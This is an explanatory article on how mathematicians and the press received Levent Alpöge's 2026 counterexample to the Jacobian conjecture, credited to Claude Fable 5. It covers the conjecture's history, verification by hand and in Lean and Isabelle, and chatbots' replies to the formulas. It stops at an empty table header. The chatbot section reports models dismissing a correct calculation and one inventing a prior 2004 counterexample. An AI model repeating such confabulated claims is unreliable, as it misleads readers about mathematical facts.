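# How mathematicians and the press received Levent Alpöge's post disproving the Jacobian conjecture

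## The Jacobian conjecture and AI mathematics before July 2026

The Jacobian conjecture is a statement in algebraic geometry about which polynomial formulas have a polynomial inverse. Mathematicians tried to prove it, on and off, for more than a century. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a short counterexample in three variables on the social network X and credited it to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's language models. The counterexample is correct and shows that the conjecture is false in every dimension from three up. The two-dimensional case is still open.

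When the post appeared, specialists already knew of many announced proofs of the Jacobian conjecture that had turned out to be wrong. Anyone who followed mathematics in the news had also seen AI systems settle two other old conjectures since May.

### What the conjecture is

A polynomial is an expression made by adding and multiplying numbers and variables, such as x² + 3xy − 7. A polynomial map is a rule that takes n numbers to n numbers, each output being a polynomial in the inputs. With n = 2, a simple one is

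F(x, y) = (x + y², y).

F moves each point (x, y) in the plane sideways by y² and keeps its height y the same. The output (u, v) determines the input, since y = v and x = u − v². So F has the inverse G(u, v) = (u − v², v), which is also a polynomial map.

The Jacobian determinant of a map is the determinant of a square table of its partial derivatives, the rates at which each output changes when one input moves and the others stay fixed. The table has a row for each output and a column for each input. In the example the rows are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. For a map of the real plane, the determinant's absolute value at a point is the factor by which the map scales a tiny area around that point. By the inverse function theorem, a map whose determinant is not zero at a point has an inverse on a small enough region around it.

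The Jacobian conjecture, in its usual form over the complex numbers, is that a polynomial map F from n complex numbers to n complex numbers has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. Specialists call a map that meets this condition a Keller map. The converse is easy to prove, as van den Essen (2026) points out in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. If F has a polynomial inverse G, then by the chain rule the Jacobian determinant of F at any point, times that of G at the image of that point, equals 1. Both factors are polynomials, so they can multiply to 1 only if both are constant.

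Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the conjecture in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) as the assertion that "local invertibility implies global invertibility". Over the complex numbers, every non-constant polynomial takes the value zero somewhere, so a determinant that is never zero must be constant. The condition on the determinant therefore means that the map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture is that such a map is reversible as a whole.

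The conjecture is easy to prove in one dimension. The determinant is the derivative, and a polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant c is a straight line, cx + d, with inverse (u − d)/c. With two or more variables, the determinant is a sum of products of derivatives, and terms of high degree can cancel, which is how the curved map above gets a determinant of 1.

The conjecture is false if the map is not required to be polynomial. The map that sends (x, y) to (eˣ, y e⁻ˣ) has determinant eˣ × e⁻ˣ = 1, yet it sends (0, y) and (2πi, y) to the same point. The conjecture also fails over the real numbers if the determinant only has to be nonzero everywhere. In 1994 Sergey Pinchuk built a polynomial map of the real plane whose determinant is never zero but which sends different points to the same output. Its determinant is not constant, so it did not disprove the conjecture, but Gao (2026)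 calls the map "an early warning" in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*.

Gao credits Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht with the theorem that a polynomial map from complex space to itself has a polynomial inverse if it never sends two points to the same output. A counterexample to the conjecture must therefore be a Keller map that sends two different inputs to the same output. Checking one takes a determinant and a little substitution, while checking a proof of the conjecture means reading every step, and the history of the problem shows how unreliable that can be.

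### Kraus, Keller and the failed proofs

For decades mathematicians dated the problem to 1939, when the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller posed it. Rodríguez Díaz (2026), in *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture*, published on 5 June, describes how a database search for an old German term for the determinant turned up an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus. Kraus, a Czech mathematician who died two years later, stated the two-variable conjecture in full and believed he had proved it. Keller extended it to any number of dimensions, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, a plain-language article from the week of the post. In July 2026 the problem was 87 years old if dated from Keller, or 142 if dated from Kraus.

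Kraus's mistake involved a difficulty that others kept running into. He fixed the first output of the map, let the second output v vary, and followed the values of x that produce it. If several values of x belong to each v, they form the branches of a single function, and Kraus wanted to show that there is only one branch. Branches can trade places only at special values of v. Kraus correctly argued that the determinant condition prevents this where x stays finite. At other values of v, x may go to infinity, and there he used a derivative that does not exist. Rodríguez Díaz writes that controlling what happens at infinity is still the main obstacle for geometric approaches to the problem. Behavior at infinity is also what allows the three-variable map of 2026 to violate the conjecture.

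The Jacobian conjecture's standing rose in 1998, when the Fields medalist Steve Smale included it as number 16 in a list of 18 problems for the next century. Smale drew up the list for the sixtieth birthday of the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold, according to van den Essen's Dutch survey of the conjecture, *Rondom het Jacobivermoeden* (2004). The conjecture was not among the seven Clay Millennium problems of 2000, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

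By then, many attempts to prove the conjecture had failed. Monash Lens lists Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both famous in their field, among those who announced proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. The best-documented failure concerns the two-variable case. In a 2004 message reproduced in the blog post *congrats carolyn*, Melvin Hochster, an algebraist at the University of Michigan, told the participants of a seminar that Carolyn Dean, a lecturer there, had proved it. Because there had been at least five published incorrect proofs and more failed attempts than anyone could count, he had spent about a hundred hours since mid-August checking every detail of the argument, and he vouched for it. Dean was to explain the proof in three talks starting on 2 December.

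The talks never took place. On 1 January 2006, an editor wrote on the discussion page for Wikipedia's article on the conjecture (*Talk:Jacobian conjecture*) that Hochster had confirmed by email that Dean retracted the proof soon after the announcement. She was then still trying to repair the flaw, which an expert had failed to find in a hundred hours of work before the announcement.

Yitang Zhang also spent seven years on the problem. He worked on it as a doctoral student at Purdue University under Tzuong-Tsieng Moh, one of the leading specialists, and finished a thesis on it in 1991. The usual account is that a key step relied on a result of Moh's that proved to be wrong, that Moh wrote no letter of recommendation, and that Zhang, unable to find an academic job, ended up working at a Subway sandwich shop. Zhang had wanted to do number theory all along, and in 2013 he became famous for a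 theorem in that field on the gaps between prime numbers.

### What was known, and what experts believed

In 1980 Stuart Wang proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree at most 2, in any number of variables. The degree of a polynomial is the highest total power in any of its terms. Gao reports that Bass, Connell and Wright, and separately Yagzhev, showed that the full conjecture would follow from a proof for maps of the form x + H(x), where every term of H has degree exactly 3. Ludwik Drużkowski narrowed this further, to maps in which each component of H is the cube of a linear expression. These reductions work only for all dimensions at once, because lowering the degree adds variables. A proof for cubic maps in three variables would therefore not have settled the conjecture in three variables.

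In two variables, mathematicians could make progress by raising the minimum degree of a possible counterexample. Moh announced in 1983 that no counterexample of degree 100 or less exists. Guccione, Guccione and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the degree of a possible counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed that bound and raised it to 108. They listed ten cases in which a pair of polynomials of degree below 125 might form a counterexample, counted five as already excluded, and excluded four more. The remaining case, with degrees 72 and 108, leads to a system of equations that they could not solve, though they thought it could be solved with enough computing power.

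All of this concerned two variables. The three-variable map that Alpöge posted has degree 7.

Some specialists doubted the conjecture, especially in three or more variables. *Some approaches toward the Jacobian conjecture* (Truong, 2015) cites a report that most participants at a 1997 conference voted that it was false. Moh, who had worked on the two-variable case, wrote that there was hardly any evidence for the conjecture in three or more variables. Edward Formanek took much the same view in 2011. A popular 2015 book, which Harvard University's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes for students, described the two-variable case as widely believed and the higher-dimensional cases as suspected to be false.

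An argument for the conjecture came from Truong, who found a condition on square matrices that would prove the conjecture in every dimension if it held for all the matrices behind Drużkowski's maps. The condition holds for typical square matrices. It would even be enough for it to hold on a dense subset of Drużkowski's matrices, meaning one that comes arbitrarily close to each of them, and Truong thought this very reasonable to expect. But Drużkowski's matrices are not typical. They all have determinant zero, for example, so the fact that the condition holds for typical matrices was weak evidence that it holds for these. Since the reductions are sound and the conjecture is false, some of Drużkowski's maps must also be counterexamples, in some larger number of variables.

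So a disproof in three variables did not overturn a consensus. The doubters had lacked an example. Polynomial maps that merge points are easy to write down, and so are maps with constant determinant, but nobody had found a map with both properties. Monash Lens quotes a 2017 comment on the question site Math Stack Exchange, whose author thought it possible that "some smart undergraduate can simply write a formula" and settle the conjecture.

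### AI results from May to July 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old guess about dots on a plane. The problem is to place a given number of dots so that as many pairs as possible lie exactly one unit apart. Nine dots in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős showed that a grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better than a simple one, and claimed that nobody could improve on it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the company gave the question to an internal general-purpose language model. After hundreds of pages of reasoning, the model found a lattice of points in a higher-dimensional space that, when flattened onto the plane, gives more such pairs than Erdős's grid.

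Mathematicians took this result more seriously than earlier AI results. Timothy Gowers of Cambridge wrote that no previous AI-generated proof had come close to its standard. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that people had missed the answer largely because they believed Erdős, and that the experts who later studied the model's argument would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. She also complained that the model had used ideas very similar to published ones without crediting them. Outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. Credit and hidden reasoning both came up again after Alpöge's post.

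The second big result came in July, when OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture to coincide with the full public release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The conjecture, from the 1970s, is about networks of dots and connecting lines in which no single line is the only link between two parts. In every such network, one can choose a set of closed loops so that each line lies on exactly two of them. The proof shows that eight loops are enough. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the proof was short and mostly combined methods people had already tried.

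OpenAI published the prompt this time, with instructions to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents, not to dismiss the problem just because it was unsolved, and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the magazine that a reputation for difficulty can keep experts and students away from a problem. He expected language models to find easy solutions to more problems that are thought to be hard.

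Amateurs were getting results too. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no professional post in mathematics, had used a language model to prove number 1196 in the collection of Erdős problems.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, between OpenAI's two announcements. Alpöge's post came forty days later.

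## The post of 19 July 2026

Alpöge's post on X began "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". In the same unpunctuated sentence he thanked a close friend, "akhil", for bringing the problem up, and "my other close friend fable" for working while the World Cup final was on. The rest of the post gave a map from three complex numbers to three complex numbers, its Jacobian determinant, and three points that the map sends to the same place.

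### The formulas

The map F takes a point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

All the coefficients are whole numbers. The map has degree 7 because its highest-degree term is x³y³z, in the first polynomial. The Jacobian determinant is −2 at every point, so F is a Keller map. F sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0), and it sends two other points there as well: (1, −3/2, 13/2) and its near-twin (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

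The last two of these points differ only in the signs of x and y. Changing both signs leaves the product xy unchanged, so the first output stays the same, while the second and third change sign. Those two outputs are both zero at (1, −3/2, 13/2), so both points give the same three outputs.

The formulas are correct, as other people confirmed within hours.

Press reports often gave the length of the counterexample as 216 characters. New Scientist used that figure and called the counterexample "tiny" in a passage that Human Progress reprinted. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* also gave the figure. But the three polynomials, as Alpöge typed them, take up only 94 characters with their outer brackets. The whole post is longer than 216 characters, since the polynomials and the opening sentence alone total 260. Yates correctly explains in *Presenter's Friend*, a newsletter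 about an appearance on BBC radio, that 216 is roughly the length of everything after the opening sentence, including the determinant and the three points.

### Why sources give two dates

Alpöge published the post at 10:19 pm on Sunday 19 July, US Eastern time. It was then 02:19 on Monday 20 July in Coordinated Universal Time and 3:19 am in London. The time comes from the post's ID number, in which X encodes when each post was made.

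The post is dated to both 19 and 20 July, and both dates are right, depending on the time zone. Gao and New Scientist date the refutation to 19 July. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date the announcement to 20 July. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) has 19 July in its text and 20 July in the embedded copy of the post.

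Alpöge posted some hours after the end of the World Cup final, which Spain and Argentina had played in New Jersey that afternoon. The Next Web reported that he posted during the match, but according to Alpöge's post, only the model's work took place during the match.

### Alpöge, Mathew and "fable"

Alpöge is a number theorist. His online CV lists a mathematics degree from Harvard in 2014 and a doctorate from Princeton in 2020, under the Fields medalist Manjul Bhargava. From 2021 to 2025 he was a Junior Fellow of Harvard's Society of Fellows, a research position for early-career scholars. Several reports in July 2026 still called him a Harvard fellow. On his home page, he lists both Harvard and Anthropic as affiliations and describes his work at Anthropic as "pt&rl", presumably short for pretraining and reinforcement learning, two stages in training a language model.

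The most recent paper on the home page, written with Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman, is on Hilbert's tenth problem. David Hilbert asked in 1900 for a procedure to decide whether a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians had long known that no such procedure exists, and Alpöge and his coauthors proved the same for a much wider family of number systems, the rings of integers of number fields. Another paper, with Brian Lawrence, gives a method that Alpöge calls "literally the world's worst algorithm". It finds all the whole-number or fractional solutions of a polynomial equation in two variables, provided that certain unproved conjectures hold.

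He also wrote a one-page disproof of a form of the unit distance conjecture, the problem on which OpenAI had announced its result in May. Reservoir, a catalog of packages for the proof assistant Lean, lists a computer-checked version as *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*. Erdős conjectured that, for some fixed number C, any n points in the plane form at most n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance one. The Lean proof shows that for every C, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more such pairs.

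None of the papers on Alpöge's list is about the Jacobian conjecture. Some of his research concerns algorithms, but they are for solving equations in number theory. Roytburg (2026) therefore overstated the connection in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, an article for Fortune, by writing that Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on "exactly this kind of problem".

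The friend who asked about the problem is Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago. Alpöge used only his first name in the post, and Roytburg gave his full name. Alpöge and Mathew shared the Mumford Prize, which Harvard gives to its most outstanding mathematics undergraduate. Alpöge did not say in the post exactly what Mathew had asked, or when.

"Fable" is Claude Fable 5. The opening sentence does not mention "Claude" or "Anthropic", and Yates wrote that week that the model was "presumably" the friend in question. In September, van den Essen stated as a known fact that Alpöge had used it.

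The joke about two close friends was also the only account of who had done what. Alpöge thanked the model for "working", which could mean anything from running calculations he had designed to finding the map with no help. Writers filled in the missing details differently. Gao wrote that Alpöge refuted the conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine said he found the function using Fable, while The Next Web said the two produced it together. Ramos and colleagues kept closest to the post, writing that Alpöge credited Mathew with prompting the question and the model with work leading to the map.

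### What Alpöge left out

The post did not include the prompt or what the model wrote while working toward the answer. Alpöge did not say how long the model had run, how many attempts it had made, or whether he had tried earlier models first. The only clue to how long the work took was the mention of the World Cup final, which does not show whether the work started before the match or continued after it. OpenAI, by contrast, had published the prompt for its cycle double cover proof days earlier.

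The post did not explain the formulas either. A reader could confirm that the determinant was −2 without learning why all the terms containing x, y or z cancel, or what had led anyone to try these polynomials. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote in September that it had not been at all clear how Alpöge found the example, except that he had used AI. He therefore worked out how someone could find one with elementary mathematics and no AI.

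Alpöge also did not link to a paper. There was no preprint, and no journal had reviewed the result, as 李 noted on 20 July in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Readers could still check the claim from the post alone, though for a long proof the lack of a paper would have been a serious gap, given the history of this problem. They did not have an account of where the map came from.

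Announcing a result this way was in character for Alpöge. His home page begins "hi im levent!!!" and continues in lower case, with jokes and strings of exclamation marks. He writes there that his last solo paper to appear in a journal dates from the year he finished his undergraduate degree. He says this was deliberate, though it hurt his career, and that he decided as a child that "they must be defeated", apparently meaning the journals.

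### His follow-up remarks

Alpöge answered some of the replies to his post. According to 李, he pointed out that the counterexample could also disprove the related Dixmier and Poisson conjectures. He had announced the Jacobian result first because that conjecture was better known.

The Dixmier conjecture concerns the Weyl algebra, the system of operators built from differentiation and multiplication by variables. The conjecture is that any map from this algebra to itself that respects addition and multiplication can be reversed. The Poisson conjecture is a parallel claim about polynomials with an extra operation from classical mechanics. Mathematicians already knew that, for each n, the nth case of either conjecture would imply the Jacobian conjecture in n dimensions. Because the three-variable map disproves the Jacobian conjecture from n = 3 up, it also disproves the other two there.

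Alpöge also wrote that, as he analyzed the counterexample, it seemed to show a "glimmer" of a positive result, The Next Web reported. This would presumably be a theorem about which Keller maps do have inverses, or about some weaker property that they all share. He promised a full write-up. The Next Web took this as a sign that more than a disproof might come of the work, though Alpöge was expressing a hope and had not stated a theorem. A later dispute concerned, in part, whether the write-up had appeared.

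He did not respond when Roytburg asked him for comment for the Fortune article. He returned to credit in a post on 9 September about three mathematicians, Alexander Borisov, Ofer Gabber and Adrian Vasiu, who had been working on related ideas before July. He wrote that they deserved credit too, to the extent that their method could plausibly have led to the counterexample.

### How far the post spread

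The news reached mathematicians overnight in Europe. At 6:37 a.m. Central European time, a little over two hours after the original post, the science fiction writer Greg Egan shared it on another social network. Egan (2026) briefly explained the conjecture, gave the three polynomials in slightly rearranged form and linked to the post. He introduced Alpöge only as "someone" and said there was no doubt about the result because it was so easy to check.

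Van den Essen heard the same day in an email from Jan Schoone, a former student. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke to the news and found that others had already verified the result. He told Roytburg that by lunchtime his colleagues in pure mathematics could talk of nothing else. Programmers were discussing the result on the forum Hacker News.

New Scientist and Wallstreetcn reported the result on 20 July, the day after the post. Later that week, Yates presented it on BBC Radio 4's *Inside Science*.

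The post had more than 20 million views when Fortune published Roytburg's article at 12:15 p.m. New York time on 21 July, about 38 hours after the post went up. X counts repeat views by the same person, so the number of people who had seen the post was smaller, and most of them could not have followed the polynomials that made up most of it.

*Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture*, a research paper from October 2026, cites the post as the first entry in its bibliography, with the post's address on X in place of a journal title.

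## How the counterexample was checked, 19 to 21 July

Anyone who remembers first-year calculus and linear algebra can check the counterexample with pencil and paper. With a, b and c for the three outputs, Alpöge's formulas are:

- a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

### The three points

At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y is zero, so a = z = −1/4, b = 0 and c = 0.

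At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy = −1/2. By coincidence 4 + 3xy is also −1/2. Since y² = 9/4, the outputs are

- a = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- b = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

At (−1, 3/2, 13/2), where the signs of x and y are reversed, a is again −1/4, b = 12/8 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0, and c = −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0.

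The small numbers in the counterexample surprised people. *On disproving and resurrecting the Jacobian conjecture (1939)* (van Tol, 2026) opened a discussion of the result on a mailing list about integer sequences. Geoffrey Caveney wrote there on 20 July that no coefficient in the formulas is larger than 4 and no coordinate of the three points is larger than 13/2.

### The determinant

The determinant takes more work, because it is a sum of six products of three partial derivatives each, and most of the derivatives have several terms. A symmetry of the map shortens the calculation. If x has weight −1, y has weight 1 and z has weight 2, and the weight of a product is the sum of the weights of its factors, then xy has weight 0 and x³z has weight −1. Every term of a has weight 2, every term of b weight 1, and every term of c weight −1.

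Differentiating a term by a variable removes one copy of that variable, which lowers the term's weight by the variable's weight. Each of the six products uses every output once and every variable once, so its weight is (2 + 1 − 1) − (−1 + 1 + 2) = 0. A term with i copies of x, j of y and k of z has weight zero only if i = j + 2k, which makes it a product of copies of xy and x²z. The determinant is therefore a polynomial in xy and x²z. When x = 1, they equal y and z. So if the determinant is −2 for all y and z when x = 1, it is −2 everywhere, including where x = 0.

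In *Graded Keller Maps and the Jacobian Conjecture*, Shaska (2026) uses the same weights with all the signs reversed and credits others with noticing the symmetry first.

These are the nine derivatives, with x set to 1 after differentiating:

| | by x | by y | by z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7y³ + 6y⁴ + 3y(1 + y)²z | 8y + 21y² + 12y³ + 3(1 + y)²z | (1 + y)³ |
| b | 12y² + 18y³ + 3(1 + y)(1 + 3y)z | 1 + 24y + 27y² + 6(1 + y)z | 3(1 + y)² |
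| c | 2 − 6y − 3z | −3 | −1 |

Adding a multiple of one column to another does not change a determinant. Subtract 3 times the last column from the middle one, and add (2 − 6y − 3z) times the last column to the first. The bottom row is now 0, 0, −1. Then add the middle column to the first, where nearly everything cancels:

| | first column | middle column | last column |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −(1 + y) | −3 − y + 12y² + 9y³ + 3(1 + y)²z | (1 + y)³ |
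| b | −2 | −8 + 6y + 18y² + 6(1 + y)z | 3(1 + y)² |
| c | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The determinant is now −1 times that of the two-by-two block in the upper left. That block's determinant is the sum of two parts:

- −(1 + y)(−8 + 6y + 18y² + 6(1 + y)z) = 8 + 2y − 24y² − 18y³ − 6(1 + y)²z
- 2(−3 − y + 12y² + 9y³ + 3(1 + y)²z) = −6 − 2y + 24y² + 18y³ + 6(1 + y)²z

Everything cancels except 8 − 6 = 2, so the Jacobian determinant is −2.

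Shaska gets the same number by an even shorter route. At (0, 0, 0), only three of the nine derivatives are nonzero: the derivative of a with respect to z is 1, that of b with respect to y is 1, and that of c with respect to x is 2. Their product is 2, and their positions in the table give it a minus sign, so the determinant is −2. This is a good check on the arithmetic, but it gives the determinant only at that point, and extending the result to other points requires already knowing that the determinant is constant.

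Tao called the check "an extremely quick verification" and found it odd that it succeeded. For a general map of degree 7 in three variables, the determinant can have degree up to 18. A polynomial of that degree has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip), and all of them have to vanish. Three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust. The weights explain much of this apparent luck. The three outputs have degrees 7, 6 and 4, so the determinant has degree at most 14, which leaves only 23 non-constant terms of weight zero that still have to cancel.

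### Three dimensions, more than three, and two

According to the conjecture, a Keller map like this one should have a polynomial inverse. That inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) to (0, 0, −1/4) and to the other two points as well. No function can do that, so the map has no inverse of any kind.

Some mathematicians state the conjecture for maps whose determinant is 1. Multiplying the first output by −1/2 changes the determinant from −2 to 1, and the three points then all go to (1/8, 0, 0). The coefficients and the points' coordinates are rational, so the same formulas also refute the conjecture over the real and rational numbers.

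Adding a fourth variable w that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in four dimensions. The new map sends (x, y, z, w) to (a, b, c, w). The table of derivatives gains a row and a column with a 1 where they meet and zeros elsewhere, so the determinant is still −2. The three points, each with w = 0 added, still map to a single point. Pissolato (2026), in *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture*, writes out the same construction for any number of extra variables.

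No similar method produces a counterexample in the plane. It would require removing an input and an output, and the determinant need not stay constant. For example, setting the input z to 0 and dropping the output c leaves a plane map whose determinant is 0 at (1, 0) and 2 at (1, −1). Shaska also proved that every Keller map of the plane with this kind of weighted symmetry has a polynomial inverse. Any plane counterexample would therefore have to lack the symmetry that makes Alpöge's map easy to check. The two-dimensional case was still open in November, according to *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map* (2026).

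### Checks by hand and by computer algebra

Greg Egan's post gave the formulas, the determinant and the three points. The mathematical physicist John Baez (2026) replied to him at 12:57 UTC on 20 July, about ten and a half hours after the original post. Baez explained that the counterexample could be checked by computer by taking the matrix of partial derivatives, showing that its determinant is −2 everywhere, and evaluating the map at the three points. "A bunch of us have done it by now," he added.

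The usual tool for this is a computer algebra system, software that calculates exactly with formulas. It treats x, y and z as symbols, multiplies out all six products and collects the terms, so the user does not need to notice the weights. The result holds at every point, which testing particular numbers could not show directly.

*Jacobian conjecture solution*, on the blog Quantum Calculus, gives a short Mathematica version of the check. Its three statements define the polynomials, compare the outputs at two of the colliding points and compare the determinant with −2. The blogger had once set the conjecture as a homework problem and was sorry to lose it. Antonov's *Jacobian conjecture counterexample by LLM* runs the symbolic calculations in two separate systems and compares the results. A reply to his post linked to code by Eric Weisstein on the reference site MathWorld. Other people gave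 the formulas to chatbots.

A computer algebra system removes the risk of a dropped minus sign, but the user has to trust the software and type the formulas correctly. So many people checked the counterexample separately, in different programs, that a shared mistake was very unlikely.

In a post on 21 July, Tao checked the counterexample a different way. He built a map from the multiplication of simple polynomials, using a construction that guarantees a constant determinant even before its value is calculated. In his coordinates the determinant is −1. Rescaling and reordering the variables turns his map into Alpöge's and the −1 into −2, so the two calculations agree.

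### Lean and Isabelle

At least two people published checks on 20 July using Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language). Ramos and colleagues cite a Lean version by D. Cureton and a separate verification by A. Harrison, which includes a Lean certificate. Buzzard told Roytburg that someone had already checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up in London. Alpöge's post had appeared at 3:19 that morning, London time. Buzzard did not say whose version he meant.

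A person still has work to do when a proof is checked in Lean, as Buzzard explains in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a 20 July post on his blog Xena. On 11 July a colleague had told him that an AI model had found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page explanation and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later and ran to 1,076 lines. He first scanned it for commands that might damage his computer, since Lean is also a programming language. Then he confirmed that the theorem used only definitions from Lean's standard mathematics library, that it stated what the colleague claimed, and that Lean accepted the proof. This took him less than five minutes, and he did not need to follow the argument.

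Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz used a different proof assistant, Isabelle. The page for their entry in Isabelle's public archive of proofs is dated 20 July, and the 19-page document is dated 21 July. They note that AI helped them write the proofs, but Isabelle checked the final version, so its correctness does not depend on the AI.

Some of the document repeats the hand calculation in stricter form. Isabelle works out the determinant from all nine derivatives in x, y and z, without the shortcut of setting x to 1. The rest deals with matters that a hand calculation normally takes for granted:

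- Ramos and colleagues define a polynomial as an expression built from constants, variables, sums, products and powers, so there can be no doubt that the map is polynomial.
- They differentiate these expressions by the usual rules, then prove that the results are the true derivatives of the functions over the complex numbers.
- They define what it means to have a polynomial inverse and prove that any map with one is one-to-one. The collision then rules out an inverse by a formal step.
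- They prove the non-invertibility result over every field of characteristic zero, meaning every number system with the ordinary four operations in which adding 1 to itself never gives 0.

The extension to higher dimensions takes up about a third of the document. In an ordinary written proof, it takes one sentence about a row and a column of zeros. In Isabelle, Ramos and colleagues write the larger determinant as a sum over all the ways of pairing rows with columns, and show that any pairing that moves one of the added coordinates contributes zero. The remaining terms add up to the original determinant, however many coordinates there are. They state that they prove nothing about two dimensions.

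The main benefit of this work is that a machine can now recheck the complete argument at any time, from the definition of a polynomial to the result in every dimension above two. Mathematicians did not need it to be convinced that the determinant is −2. Readers do have to look at the few lines of definitions, because Ramos and colleagues wrote their own for polynomials and Keller maps.

### How long other results took

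OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, announced on 20 May, was also a counterexample, but nobody could check it by putting numbers into a formula. At first the public had to rely on mathematicians who had read the argument before the announcement and said they believed it. Buzzard writes that he knew many of them and trusted a few. His first question was whether there was a Lean version, and there was none.

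Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had a partial formal proof in Lean. It confirmed that the result follows from a deep theorem in number theory, but the proof of that theorem takes more than a hundred pages and had not been written in Lean. On 26 June, 37 days after the announcement, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formal proof. OpenAI's model Sol had written its 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks. Lean's whole mathematics library, built over nine years, has 2.3 million lines.

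Carolyn Dean's flawed proof of the two-variable Jacobian conjecture was slower to check, and Hochster spent a hundred hours on it. He outlined the argument in a message that Agol forwarded to a newsgroup (*lectures on Jacobian conjecture*, 2004). Dean used a supposed counterexample to build a sequence of whole numbers. One "delicate argument" was meant to show that the sequence was bounded and another that it was not, a contradiction that would have proved the conjecture. Both relied on earlier theorems, one of which Hochster called difficult. A reader can check Alpöge's map in an afternoon by repeating the calculation, without relying on any earlier theorem.

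## What chatbots did when shown the counterexample

The counterexample fits in one short message, so people could paste it into a chatbot, and within days sharing the replies had become a minor joke on X. Every public model in July 2026 had been trained on text collected before 19 July, and nearly everything in that text about the Jacobian conjecture described it as an open problem. A model without web search therefore had only that text and the pasted calculation, which contradicted it.

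### Anecdotes from Hacker News

Most of the early reports are anecdotes from the Hacker News discussion that followed the post. Users picked the replies that amused them, rarely gave their settings, and usually tried only once.

Several users described chatbots checking the counterexample repeatedly. One watched Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, verify the map in seven ways. Another gave ChatGPT the formulas and asked about the function without mentioning the conjecture. The model calculated the determinant and worked out what it implied. It repeated the arithmetic four times and wrote its own small checking program, in case its copy of the algebra software SymPy had been tampered with. GPT-5.6 Sol, on its Max setting, ran several algebra packages, did the calculation by hand and searched dozens of mathematics websites. It did not find Alpöge's post, which was still new.

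On a medium setting, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. It replied that the conjecture was still open, so the formula probably contained "a subtle typographical error". This is a poor objection, because the formulas as typed refute the conjecture.

One user asked the Chinese model GLM 5.2 about the counterexample several times, at two levels of reasoning effort, and each time it wrongly rejected it. Qwen 3.6 27B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, gave two users opposite answers. One got a correct verification, along with a claim that someone named Shestakov had already found a counterexample in 2004. Ivan Shestakov and Ualbai Umirbaev did publish a well-known paper on polynomial maps in three variables that year, but the maps in it have inverses. The other user, who ran a compressed copy of the model, got the incorrect answer that the determinant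 was not constant.

Some users quoted from reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In a trace from Google's Gemma, the check succeeds, but the next lines suggest that the map may be a fake that somebody has already debunked. VibeThinker 3B, a very small model, reached the right conclusion, then repeatedly argued against it on the grounds that the problem was unsolved, and gave just "-2" as its final answer.

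Web search affected chatbots' responses once news of Alpöge's post was online. When a user told Gemini Pro that the polynomials had come to him in a dream, the model found the news and put "dreamt" in quotation marks in its reply.

### Max Woolf's test

The data scientist Max Woolf made a more systematic comparison in late July. He sent the same message to 14 models from 14 developers through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. None of the models could search the web, and he left all settings at their defaults. The message began with a plea for help from someone who thought they had found a counterexample, then gave the three polynomials, the determinant and the three points from Alpöge's post.

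| Reply to the first message | Models |
|---|---|
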